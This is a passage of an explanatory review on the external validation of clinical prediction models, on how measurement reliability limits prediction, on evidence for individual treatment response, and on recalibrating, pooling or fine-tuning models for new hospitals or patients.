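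Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the less common outcome. Of the five schizophrenia trials, only the three adult ones had more than 100 patients in remission.

### Why no single test settles the matter

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "validated", partly because patients differ between places, even under the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Measurements also differ, because equipment varies and doctors judge the same thing differently. When seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52.

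A model's results can also change because patients and care change over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% at the start, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% at the end, when 2.8% died. Its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only discrimination would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

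Acting on a model's predictions can make them wrong. If doctors give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk and the care works, fewer of them will die than the model predicted. Someone comparing predictions with outcomes might then mistake the lives saved by using the model for evidence that it overestimates risk.

No amount of testing can guarantee that a model will work in the future, but Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results in tens of varied locations would be reassuring. They mainly object to treating one favourable test as permanent approval. They also question journals that require an external validation with every new model, because this can encourage researchers to pick one setting where the model does well. Collins and colleagues make the same criticism and add that unfavourable validations probably often go unpublished. Both teams would prefer more studies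 of promising existing models to more new models. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend that hospitals check a model locally before using it and monitor it afterwards.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Under the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, researchers should describe where and when they collected the data and who was eligible. If they test a model on new patients, they should report how these patients differ from the training patients in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome. For studies with several hospitals or datasets, Collins and colleagues refer readers to TRIPOD-Cluster, an extension that covers tests that leave out one group at a time.

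PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging studies rather than reporting them. Reviewers assess a model's development separately from its evaluation, so a carefully built model can still get a poor rating for how researchers tested it. They also judge applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. A well-run test on trial volunteers could therefore have a low risk of bias but provide little evidence of how the model would perform in an emergency department.

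Many studies report no external test. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in psychiatry, in which 20.0% and 29.9% of studies had tested their models externally. *Predicting Pharmacological Treatment Response in Migraine Using AI/ML* found that 10 of 12 studies had used only internal validation. Costa and colleagues reviewed 22 recent papers on predicting mental health problems, of which four used external data and five reported no test on separate patients.

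The number of models counted as externally validated also depends on how reviewers define external validation. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* examined seven models that predict the outcomes of peritonitis, an abdominal infection, in people on peritoneal dialysis. One of the seven had been externally validated under a strict definition, and three had been under a looser one. None had been tested on patients recruited for that purpose after the model was finished.

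## Estimating how much of the difference between patients can be predicted

A model that fails on new patients may have been trained on too few patients. But a larger study won't help much if the measurements carry little information about the outcome. Three things can limit a model's accuracy even with unlimited training data. Patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as a gene or a stressful home. The recorded values may contain errors. And chance may partly decide what happens to a patient, so two identical patients could still have different outcomes.

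All three look the same in a failed model, because in each case patients with similar recorded values have different outcomes. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) use "aleatoric uncertainty" for chance in the outcome and "epistemic uncertainty" for anything that comes from not knowing the best possible model.

### When everyone has the same risk

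Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 30% of a complication, and about 300 of them have it. A perfect model predicts a risk of 30% for everyone, which is perfectly calibrated. If the model has to give a yes or no answer, the most accurate answer is "no complication" for everyone, which is right for about 70% of patients. Any "yes" would be right only 30% of the time. Because every patient gets the same prediction, the model's AUC is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model might beat these figures in one small test set, but only by luck.

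The same 300 complications could also come from patients whose risks differ:

| Patients' true risks | Best accuracy | Best AUC | Predictable share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 70% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 10% for half, 50% for the other half | 70% | 0.74 | 19% |
| 100% for three in ten, 0% for the rest | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average risk of 0.3 is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. In the middle row, each patient's risk is 0.2 above or below the average, so the risks have a variance of 0.04. Differences in risk therefore account for 19% of the variance in outcomes, and chance accounts for the rest. Accuracy is no better in this row than in the first, although a model that separates the two halves would be useful to a doctor.

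A team with no useful measurements can't tell which row describes its patients. If it is the middle row, the team might find a blood test that sorts patients into the two halves but misplaces one in five. The risks in the two groups sorted by the test would be 18% and 42%, and the AUC would be 0.64. A more precise test could raise the AUC to as much as 0.74, but raising it further would require information beyond which half each patient belongs to.

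Barreñada and colleagues argue that a patient has no single true risk, because the risk depends on which other patients we compare them with. In the middle row, 30% is a correct risk for someone who hasn't had the blood test, and 10% or 50% is correct afterwards, depending on the result. Another discovery might split the groups again. Any limit on prediction therefore applies to a given set of measurements, and some of what looks like chance today may be a difference nobody has measured.

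### How measurement error lowers a correlation

For continuous outcomes, researchers can calculate how much measurement error limits prediction. Let T be a patient's true value on some input and U the true outcome. The recorded values are X = T + e and Y = U + g, where e and g are errors. The reliability of X, written R_X, is the share of its variance that comes from T. Researchers estimate it from repeat measurements as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

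1. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they don't affect the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U).
2. The errors do add to the spread. Since R_X = var(T)/var(X), the standard deviation of X is SD(T)/√R_X, and likewise for Y.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_X × R_Y)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. The input then appears to explain 14% of the variance in the outcome instead of 36%. With these measurements, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only 0.63.

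For a finished model, the reliability of the outcome is often enough to estimate the upper limit on what can be predicted. If the reliability is 0.5, the model's predictions can't explain more than half of the variance in the recorded outcome, however good the inputs are.

The formula can give the wrong answer if the errors in the two measures are related. When the same psychiatrist rates a patient's symptoms and daily functioning in one interview, an overly gloomy judgement may affect both ratings and make the correlation too high. The reliability, like any ICC, also depends on which patients are rated and the time between ratings, so ratings repeated on the same afternoon would set the ceiling too high.

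### A measured loss in brain scans

Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, tested this on 550 adults. They used functional MRI to predict cognitive test scores and grip strength. Then they added random noise to the scores, making 100 noisy versions at each level of reliability, and measured how well new models trained on these versions performed. The table gives R², the share of variance explained. The formula column is the original R² multiplied by 0.6 and divided by the original reliability.

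| Outcome | Original reliability | Original R² | Formula at reliability 0.6 | Measured at about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cognition | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Crystallised cognition (learned knowledge) | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Grip strength | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The measured loss was larger than the formula predicts, probably because the formula covers only the effect of noise on testing. The training data was noisy too, so the models learned less well.

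Noise also made the results erratic. When reliability was 0.46, R² for grip strength ranged from −0.01 to 0.12 depending on which random noise the team had added. The people and scans were the same, so the noise alone determined whether brain scans appeared useless or moderately informative for this task.

Many real tests are this noisy. Gell and colleagues estimated the reliability of 36 behavioural measures in another dataset and found a median of 0.63. The more reliable measures were easier to predict (r = 0.62), and only those with excellent reliability had an R² above 0.05. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results from adding noise, since the reliable measures may also have been more strongly related to the brain.

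### What one treatment, given once, can show

Doctors often want to know whether a patient will do better with a treatment than without it, which is harder to know than how the patient will do. In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), the statistician Stephen Senn imagines 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction who each try a new treatment once. It works for 700 of them. The treatment could always work for 70% of men and never for the others, or it could equally work 70% of the time for every man, in which case there are no "responders" to find. Intermediate cases also fit the result.

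Adding a placebo group shows whether a drug works on average but doesn't show which patients respond to it. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018), Senn gives an example in which 60% of people with a headache are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol and 50% after a placebo. We would see the same percentages whether 60% of people always recovered with paracetamol and the rest never did, or everyone recovered with it 60% of the time.

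Giving each patient both treatments once isn't enough either. In Senn's 2004 example of a crossover trial, 32 people with asthma take two drugs one after the other, and 24 of them can breathe out at least 200 ml more in one second with salmeterol than with salbutamol. This split could arise by chance even if all patients benefited equally, so it doesn't show that only three quarters respond better to salmeterol. Suppose salmeterol's advantage is 250 ml in everyone, and each measurement varies within a person with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or 141 ml. The 200 ml cut-off is 50 ml below the average difference, or 0.35 standard deviations, so 36% of patients would miss it by chance, which is more than the quarter who missed it in the example.

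Real data can show the same problem. Senn's 2018 article describes a trial in which 71 patients received two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower one. If response were a fixed property of the patient, hardly anyone should respond only to the lower dose. Ordinary fluctuation from one occasion to the next is a better explanation.

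Results for groups of patients can be misleading in the same way. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol, more patients died on the drug than on placebo at 10 of the 31 centres, and one team took this as a sign that the drug harms some kinds of patients. Senn and a colleague reanalysed the trial and found no more variation between centres than chance would produce. With so few deaths per centre, they would have expected about ten such reversals by chance.

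Senn objects to searching for genes that explain a difference in response between patients before anyone has shown that there is one. Genes can't explain more of the variation in response than the part that lies between patients. He doesn't object to testing a cancer drug in patients whose tumours carry a mutation chosen in advance.

### Giving each treatment more than once

To separate lasting response from fluctuation, researchers have to repeat the comparison in the same people. If they ran the asthma trial twice and response were a fixed trait, 24 patients would pass the cut-off both times and the other eight would fail both times. If the two results were independent, we would expect 18 patients to pass twice, 12 to pass once and two to fail twice.

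It is better to use the measurements themselves than a cut-off. In a repeated crossover trial, each patient goes through several cycles, and each cycle includes both treatments in random order. The difference between the treatments in one cycle is the average effect, plus the patient's lasting deviation from it, plus fluctuation. Let V_P be the variance of the lasting deviations and V_F the variance of the fluctuation. One cycle per patient can reveal only the sum, V_P + V_F. With k cycles, the spread of each patient's own differences gives V_F, and

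variance of the patients' averages = V_P + V_F/k

Suppose patients with asthma go through three cycles. Within patients, the differences have a variance of 20,000 (a standard deviation of 141 ml), and the patients' averages have a variance of 16,700. V_P is then 16,700 − 20,000/3, or about 10,000 (a standard deviation of 100 ml). If the average advantage is 250 ml, the lasting advantage is between about 50 and 450 ml for 95% of patients, a variation that would be worth predicting.

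Doctors call this design an N-of-1 trial when they use it for a single patient. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) explains how to combine such trials when they follow a common protocol. Twelve patients with three cycles each give 36 differences between treatments. Estimating the average effect uses one degree of freedom and estimating differences between patients uses 11, which leaves 24 for estimating fluctuation within patients, whereas one cycle per patient would leave none.

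Some designs repeat a treatment but still can't isolate individual response. *Submitted for Your Consideration* discusses one of these, the Balaam design, which gives each patient treatment A twice, B twice, A then B, or B then A. It can't isolate individual response because no patient gets both treatments more than once.

*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) describes the plan for a Swedish trial that used repeated treatments to compare four blood pressure drugs. Each patient would go through six treatment periods in random order, taking two of the drugs twice and the other two once. Each period would last up to eight weeks, with a week of placebo in between. Neither patients nor staff would know which drug was in use. Without the repeats, a patient might seem to do better on one drug only because they took it in summer.

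*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a trial that randomised 280 patients and recorded 1,468 treatment periods. Patients differed consistently in how well they responded to lisinopril or candesartan compared with hydrochlorothiazide or amlodipine (p < 0.001). The researchers ruled out large individual differences between lisinopril and candesartan, and between hydrochlorothiazide and amlodipine. They estimated that choosing the best drug for each person could lower systolic pressure by another 4.4 mm Hg on average.

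This is strong evidence that patients really do differ in how they respond to drugs, at least among people with mildly raised blood pressure. But the 4.4 mm Hg is the potential gain from knowing each patient's best drug, and a model that predicts the best drug from a blood sample would probably achieve less.

Few conditions allow a repeated crossover trial. Surgery for appendicitis, for example, cannot be repeated in the same patient. *Response heterogeneity* notes that repeated crossovers are often too long, too expensive or unethical, and that the effects of some treatments, such as psychological therapy, may not wear off between periods. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* similarly notes that N-of-1 trials mostly suit stable conditions and treatments with reversible effects.

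### Comparing the spread of outcomes on a drug and on placebo

Since repeated crossover trials are rare, researchers have looked in ordinary placebo-controlled trials for signs that patients respond differently to a drug. A drug that helps everyone by the same amount shifts all the outcomes but leaves their spread unchanged, while outcomes might vary more on a drug that helps some people much more than others. The variability ratio is the standard deviation of outcomes on the drug divided by the standard deviation on placebo.

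*Evaluation of differences in individual treatment response in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (2019) combined 52 antipsychotic trials with a total of 15,360 patients. Symptom changes varied slightly less on the drugs than on placebo, with a variability ratio of 0.97 (95% interval 0.95 to 0.99). The paper found no sign that the drugs' effect differed from patient to patient and called the average effect "a reasonable assumption for the individual patient", but acknowledged that some subgroups might still respond differently.

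Another team analysed trials with 17,202 patients and also found less variation on antipsychotics, according to *Understanding variability*, an overview of the method. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) applied the same method to depression in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*. Studies of this kind in depression have also found little sign that drugs increase variation.

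### Why equal spread can hide different effects

Suppose half of a trial's patients would improve by 0 points on placebo and 30 on the drug, and the other half by 20 on placebo and 10 on the drug. The two halves are 20 points apart on either treatment, so the variability ratio is exactly 1. The average benefit is 10 points, but half of the patients do 30 points better on the drug than on placebo, and the other half do 10 points worse.

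Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, worked out the general relationship. Let ν be the variability ratio, h the standard deviation of the drug's effects divided by the standard deviation of the changes on placebo, and ρ the correlation between a patient's change on placebo and the drug's effect on that patient. Then

ν² = 1 + h² + 2ρh

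If ρ is zero or positive, a ratio of 1 means that the effect is constant. If ρ is negative, the last two terms can cancel. Without knowing ρ, we know only that h lies between |1 − ν| and 1 + ν. For a ratio of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 20 points on placebo, the drug's effects could have a standard deviation from 0.6 to 39 points.

Trials can't measure ρ directly, because nobody takes the drug and the placebo at the same time. McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues tried to estimate it in three ways in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia* (2022). Several of these researchers had worked on the earlier analysis of the same 17,202 patients.

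| Method | Data | Estimate of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Change on placebo against later change on the drug | Patients who took placebo first | −0.62 |
| Change on placebo against an effect predicted from age, sex and severity | One trial, 88 patients on placebo | −0.32 |
| Average placebo change against average drug effect | 66 trials | −0.39 |

With the mildest estimate, −0.32, they calculated that the drugs' effects had a standard deviation of 13.5 points on the usual 30-item symptom scale, around an average benefit of 8.6. A quarter of patients would gain at least 17.7 points, and another quarter would do at least half a point worse than on placebo, some of them much worse. *Understanding variability* describes this as finding greater variability of response on the drugs, but the assumption about ρ had changed between the two papers, while the outcomes in the trials had not become more variable.

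A negative correlation is plausible because a patient who improves a lot on placebo has less room to benefit from a drug. The 2019 ratio of 0.97 also supports it, since by Volkmann's formula that ratio is possible only if ρ is −0.24 or lower.

The size of the correlation is much less certain. Reusing placebo results can bias all three methods towards a negative value, although McCutcheon and colleagues saw no reason for such a bias. The first method uses the score at the end of the placebo period as both the end of the placebo change and the start of the drug change. If that score is too good by chance, the placebo response looks too large and the drug effect too small. If the three scores were pure noise with equal variance, the correlation would be −0.5. The other two methods also use the same placebo results on both sides of the correlation, though the bias may be smaller.

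Another problem with the 13.5-point figure is that Volkmann's equation has two solutions when the ratio is below 1. With a ratio of 0.97, a ρ of −0.32 and a placebo standard deviation of 20, the drug's effects could have a standard deviation of either 10.6 or 2.2 points. The published estimate corresponds to the larger solution, and the data don't show which one is right.

Even a correct estimate would not answer Senn's question. A patient might benefit little from a drug this month because they were about to recover anyway, but benefit a lot during the next relapse. That counts as variation in the drug's effect, but no stable characteristic of the patient would predict it. McCutcheon and colleagues are right that the variance studies don't rule out individual response, but their results support personalised treatment less strongly than they suggest.

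Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025) prove in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* that a difference in variance rules out a constant effect, even if nobody measured the characteristics that change the effect. They developed their test for trials of cooling after cardiac arrest, where details such as the time until advanced life support are hard to record. They warn that equal variances don't prove that the effect is constant, although they expect exact cancellation to be uncommon.

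### Deciding what to improve

1. State whether the goal is to predict an outcome or to predict which treatment will work better for a patient.
2. Repeat the outcome measurement, and the most important inputs, in some of the patients. Choose an interval over which their health shouldn't really change, and calculate the reliabilities.
3. Set the ceiling. For a model's predictions, the highest possible correlation with the recorded outcome is the square root of the outcome's reliability.
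4. Train the model on a quarter, half and all of the patients, and test each version on the same separate patients to see whether performance is still rising.
5. Compare the results with the table.

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The outcome or a key input has low reliability | Improve or repeat that measurement |
| Reliability is high and performance still rises with more patients | Recruit more patients |
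| Reliability is high but performance has levelled off well below the ceiling | Look for new kinds of measurement |
| Performance is close to the ceiling | Stop tuning the model and ask whether it is useful as it is |
| The goal is to choose treatments, but nobody has shown that individual response lasts | Run a repeated crossover if possible, or predict outcomes instead |

Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.35 with a single symptom rating whose reliability is 0.5. The highest correlation any model could be expected to reach with that rating is √0.5, or 0.71, so the correlation with patients' true symptoms is about 0.35/0.71, or 0.49. Averaging three ratings would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the observed correlation to about 0.49 × √0.75, or 0.43, without any change to the model. Retraining on the averaged ratings might raise the correlation further.

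More reliable measurements can greatly reduce the number of patients needed to train a model. When Gell and colleagues predicted age from brain scans, training on 652 participants gave an R² of 0.15 with a measurement reliability of 0.81. With a reliability of 0.49, they needed all 4,450 training participants to reach 0.14. The reduction was smaller for outcomes with a weaker link to the scans, where the more reliable training set had to be at least half as large as the noisier one for similar accuracy.

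Adding more patients also can't settle disagreements about how to measure something. Barreñada and colleagues trained models on synthetic data to predict whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous, then tested them on 100 real patients. With 10,000 training patients, changing only the training sample made a patient's predicted risk vary over a range of 4 percentage points on average. The range was 39 points when they also varied the type of model, the hospital, and choices such as how to define the size of a tumour.

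Step 2 is impossible for an outcome such as death, which can't be repeated. A team can instead add a new kind of measurement and see whether predictions improve on new patients. If they do, some of the variation that looked like chance came from an unmeasured difference between patients. If they don't, the remaining variation may be chance, or the team may have measured the wrong thing. In the schizophrenia trials, where pooling more patients hadn't helped, researchers could have rated some patients twice, at far less cost than another trial.

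## Adapting a model to a person or a hospital

When a model does badly on new patients, a hospital can often correct it with some of its own data. The options below are in rough order of how much data they need.

| Adaptation | What the new data must supply | Can it change the ranking of patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the average risk | One number | No |
| Refitting calibration | Two numbers | No |
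| Personal baseline | Each person's usual value for each input | Yes |
| Partial pooling | Each person's difference from the average, with help from everyone else's data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | New values for some or all of the model's weights | Yes |
| Separate model per person | Everything, from one person's records | Yes |

### Resetting the average risk

EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model mentioned earlier, came to predict an average risk of 7.6% when only 2.8% of patients died. The simplest correction keeps the model's weights and adds one constant, a, to every patient's log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]:

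new log odds = a + old log odds

To bring the average down from 7.6% to 2.8%, the constant *a* has to be about −1.05, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.35. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 8%, and one of 5% becomes 1.8%. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a paper on stroke, finds the exact constant by fitting a logistic regression in which *a* is the only free parameter.

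Resetting a model's average prediction needs only the original predictions and the outcomes of recent patients, but enough of those patients must have had the predicted event. With 100 deaths, the corrected odds are uncertain by about 20% either way. With ten, the right odds could be almost twice as high or half as high. Resetting the average also fails if the model's error differs between patients, because no single constant can correct a model that overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

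### Refitting calibration

Logistic recalibration adds a slope, b:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme, and a slope below 1 makes them less extreme. With an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 0.5, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. Estimating the slope requires more patients than estimating the average risk, and the patients must differ in risk.

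Neither correction changes the ranking of patients as long as b is positive, so the AUC, which depends only on that ranking, stays the same. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that better discrimination requires changing the model itself, for example by adding risk factors. Even then, discrimination may not improve. In *Validation and update of a multivariable prediction model*, three updated versions of a liver cancer model were better calibrated than the original, but all three had the same c-statistic, 0.982, including one with revised weights.

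Recalibration can raise an AUC misleadingly. If two hospitals each reset the model's average prediction, the order of patients within each hospital stays the same, but patients from one can move past patients from the other. An AUC calculated on both hospitals together can therefore rise even though the model ranks patients within each hospital no better than before.

Moving the decision threshold has similar limits. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, took models that detect COVID-19 in emergency patients and exchanged them between four NHS trusts. Resetting the threshold with local data raised average sensitivity from 67% to 79% at one trust and from 71% to 88% at another, but didn't change the AUC. Lowering a threshold to catch more cases usually produces more false positives.

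For many hospitals, recalibration may be enough. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* updated a model that predicts the outcome of early pregnancies whose location is unclear. In new places, the original model had a Brier score (the average squared gap between predictions and outcomes, so lower is better) of 0.286. The score was 0.278 after resetting the averages, 0.267 after full recalibration, 0.266 after refitting the weights and 0.262 after adding a predictor. Full recalibration gave about four fifths of the total improvement.

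A formal test in that paper nevertheless selected refitting over recalibration. By contrast, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none, but that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a statistical test can detect an improvement of 0.001, which is too small for a doctor to notice.

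### Comparing people with their own baseline

A resting heart rate of 70 is ordinary for most adults but high for a runner whose rate is usually 50. A model can take this into account by using

z = (x − m)/s

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the person's earlier measurements. If the runner's s is 4, a rate of 70 gives z = 5. For someone with the same s whose usual rate is 72, it gives −0.5.

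Subtracting a person's baseline m, the mean of their earlier measurements, from a new measurement x removes lasting differences between people. This requires no diagnoses, but it does require repeated measurements, which are cheap with a smartwatch and expensive with an MRI scanner. A baseline from only a few measurements is noisy. With n earlier measurements, the variance of x − m is (1 + 1/n) times the within-person variance, so a baseline from four measurements adds 25%. A clinic still needs a threshold to decide which deviations are larger than noise.

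The main danger is that adjusting for a baseline removes important information. Someone with lasting high blood pressure has a z near zero on a typical day but is still at high risk of a stroke, so the model should usually keep the person's average as a second input. A baseline recorded during an illness makes the illness look normal, and if the baseline updates continuously, a slow decline can go unnoticed because the baseline shifts with it. In a study, m and s must come only from data recorded before the test period.

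### Partial pooling

With only a few measurements, a person's own average may be a worse guide than the average of everyone else. Partial pooling combines the two. Suppose a symptom score averages 20 in the population. People's true averages have a variance of 4, and one person's scores vary from day to day with a variance of 16. A patient's four scores average 26. The weight on the patient's own average is

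w = between-person variance/(between-person variance + within-person variance/n) = 4/(4 + 16/4) = 0.5

so the estimate is 0.5 × 26 + 0.5 × 20, or 23. The weight is 0.5 because the average of four scores has a variance of 16/4 = 4 from daily fluctuation, as much as the variance between people.

| Measurements | Weight on own average | Squared error, population average | Squared error, own average | Squared error, partial pooling |
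|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The errors in the table are expected values over many people. The weight is also the ICC of an average of n measurements, which is 0.2 for one score and 0.5 for four. The estimate for someone with no history is the population average, so the method works from the first visit. After 64 measurements, using other people's data makes almost no difference.

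The same calculation works for a hospital's average risk, or for a relationship such as how much a meal raises a person's glucose. Multilevel models estimate all of these together, but they need repeated measurements from many people to estimate the variances. *Using Digital Phenotyping for Depression Screening in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, for example, applied a multilevel model to depressive symptoms.

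Partial pooling is best on average, but it pulls unusual people's estimates too far towards the population average. A patient whose true average is 28, four standard deviations above the population's, would typically get an estimate of 24 after four measurements. The formula also assumes that measurements are independent, so it would give too much weight to four scores from one afternoon, which provide little information about other days.

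### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on local data, usually in small steps. Unlike recalibration, it can correct relationships that differ between places or people. Yang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives at the same four trusts. The first two columns show averages over models from the other trusts.

| Trust | Unchanged model (AUC) | Fine-tuned model (AUC) | Trust's own model (AUC) |
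|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

At the three larger trusts, each with more than 10,000 patients, a model trained from scratch on local data did best. At Bedfordshire, which had 1,177 patients, the fine-tuned models did better than the local one. We would expect this from partial pooling, since borrowed information matters most where local data are scarce. But the confidence intervals for Bedfordshire ran from about 0.83 to 1.00, so chance could also explain the difference.

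Fine-tuning requires labelled local data and access to the model's weights, which a vendor may not provide. It can also make a network lose what it learned from earlier patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues used small training steps to limit this and suggest freezing part of a larger network. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable monitors, warns that a model tuned to one person may overfit, or perform worse if that person's future data differ from the tuning data.

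The benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the model. *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned general forecasting models on glucose data from groups of people. In people with type 1 diabetes, this reduced the errors of two small models by 6.5% to 18.4%. A different model got slightly worse in several tests on people with type 2 diabetes or no diabetes.

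### Why a group result may not describe a person

The case for a separate model per person is that a relationship across people can differ from the relationship within one person. People who type fast tend to make fewer errors because they have more practice. But when any one person types faster than usual, they make more errors. A model trained on one observation per typist would wrongly predict that each of them could make fewer errors by typing faster.

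*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) looked for such differences in six datasets with repeated measurements. In one of them, 78 people, more than half with anxiety or depression, answered questions about their mood four times a day for a month. The correlation between fear and avoidance of activities averaged 0.46 across people at one moment. Within a person over time, it averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between people. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that some individuals showed no correlation and a few showed a negative one, so a model that predicts more avoidance whenever fear rises would be wrong for those few.

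Fisher and colleagues emphasise that, in the raw data, correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between group samples. That ratio is hard to interpret because larger groups would have increased it without any change in the people. With 78 people per sample, a correlation of 0.46 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.09, close to the 0.11 they observed between groups. It is more informative to compare the variation between individuals with what chance would produce. For correlations calculated from about 130 surveys each, that should be a standard deviation of about 0.08, or somewhat more because successive answers are alike. The observed standard deviation between individuals was far higher, at 0.23, so most of the differences between people were probably real.

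Group and individual results agreed in some of the datasets, with similar averages in four of nine comparisons, all between positive and negative emotions. Other research found worse disagreement. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* used data from over 4,000 people and found that associations between brain activity and behaviour often reversed direction between the group and the individual.

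Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that group results can apply to individuals even when people differ, if the analysis accounts for what makes them differ. For instance, if fear leads to avoidance mainly in people with an anxiety disorder, a model that includes the diagnosis could serve people with and without the disorder. They also note that randomisation lets researchers interpret a treatment effect for the average person, if the effect is stable over time.

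This seems right, so Fisher and colleagues' results are a better argument against one uniform model than for completely separate ones. A multilevel model can give each person a different relationship between fear and avoidance. Fisher and colleagues object that such models describe a person's deviation from the group rather than true variation within the person. That may matter for explaining how one person's symptoms work. For prediction, the better estimate is the one with the smaller error, which is usually the pooled one when the person's history is short.

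### Why separate models are often impractical

Many people don't have enough data for a model of their own. Kairamkonda, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks*, started with 187 students who had reported a panic attack and had enough data from a wearable ring, but had to exclude 148 of them. For 129 of those excluded, the training data, the test data or both contained only weeks with an attack or only weeks without one, so a model couldn't learn to distinguish the two or couldn't be tested on it. That left 39 students, about one in five, who could have separate models. Each was supposed to complete 84 daily surveys.

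One patient may not provide enough data to train a model, even with a glucose sensor that gives a reading every five minutes. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* had at most ten days of data per child. Training on those data alone gave poor predictions, so the researchers adapted models trained on other people. *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems* recommends treating calibration data as a burden on the user and reporting how many minutes, labelled samples and sessions each person had to provide.

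A patient with no history can't have a personal model at all, and a subject-wise split can't test one.

### Comparisons that test on later data

Researchers should test a personal model, like any forecast for a known patient, on the person's later records. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026), personal models predicted mood with up to 90% accuracy when the researchers used a 75/25 split of each person's data. Accuracy fell below 40% when they held out a complete day, apparently because the models had learned the characteristics of particular days.

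Three studies from 2026 tested their models on later data from the same people: Kairamkonda and colleagues; *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (Goldblum, Shi and colleagues); and *PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang).

| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairamkonda and colleagues | 39 students with panic attacks | General against personal model | Lift over guessing of 0.99 against 1.17 |
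| Goldblum and colleagues | 13 hospital patients with suspected or known epilepsy | General against fine-tuned seizure detector | 77% fewer false alarms (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 people with type 1 diabetes | Personal glucose models with 1 day, 15 days or about 22 days of data | Error of 27.2, 18.3 or 16.2 mg/dL, 30 minutes ahead |

The panic attack study is the only one of the three that compares general and personal models. Its models predicted whether a student would have an attack in the next week, and the study tested them on each student's last block of surveys. Lift is the area under the precision-recall curve divided by the share of weeks with an attack, so guessing gives a lift of 1. An attack followed in 45% of test weeks on average, and at that rate a lift of 1.17 means an area of about 0.53, compared with 0.45 for guessing.

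Personal models did better with all four algorithms, but the advantage was barely significant with logistic regression (p = 0.047) and not significant with the other three. Each student had about 24 test observations, but these were overlapping weeks, equivalent to only three or four separate ones. A simple model that used only recent panic attacks had a lift of 1.14, almost as good as the ring's 1.17. Personal models may well be better, but these results are weak evidence that the ring adds anything.

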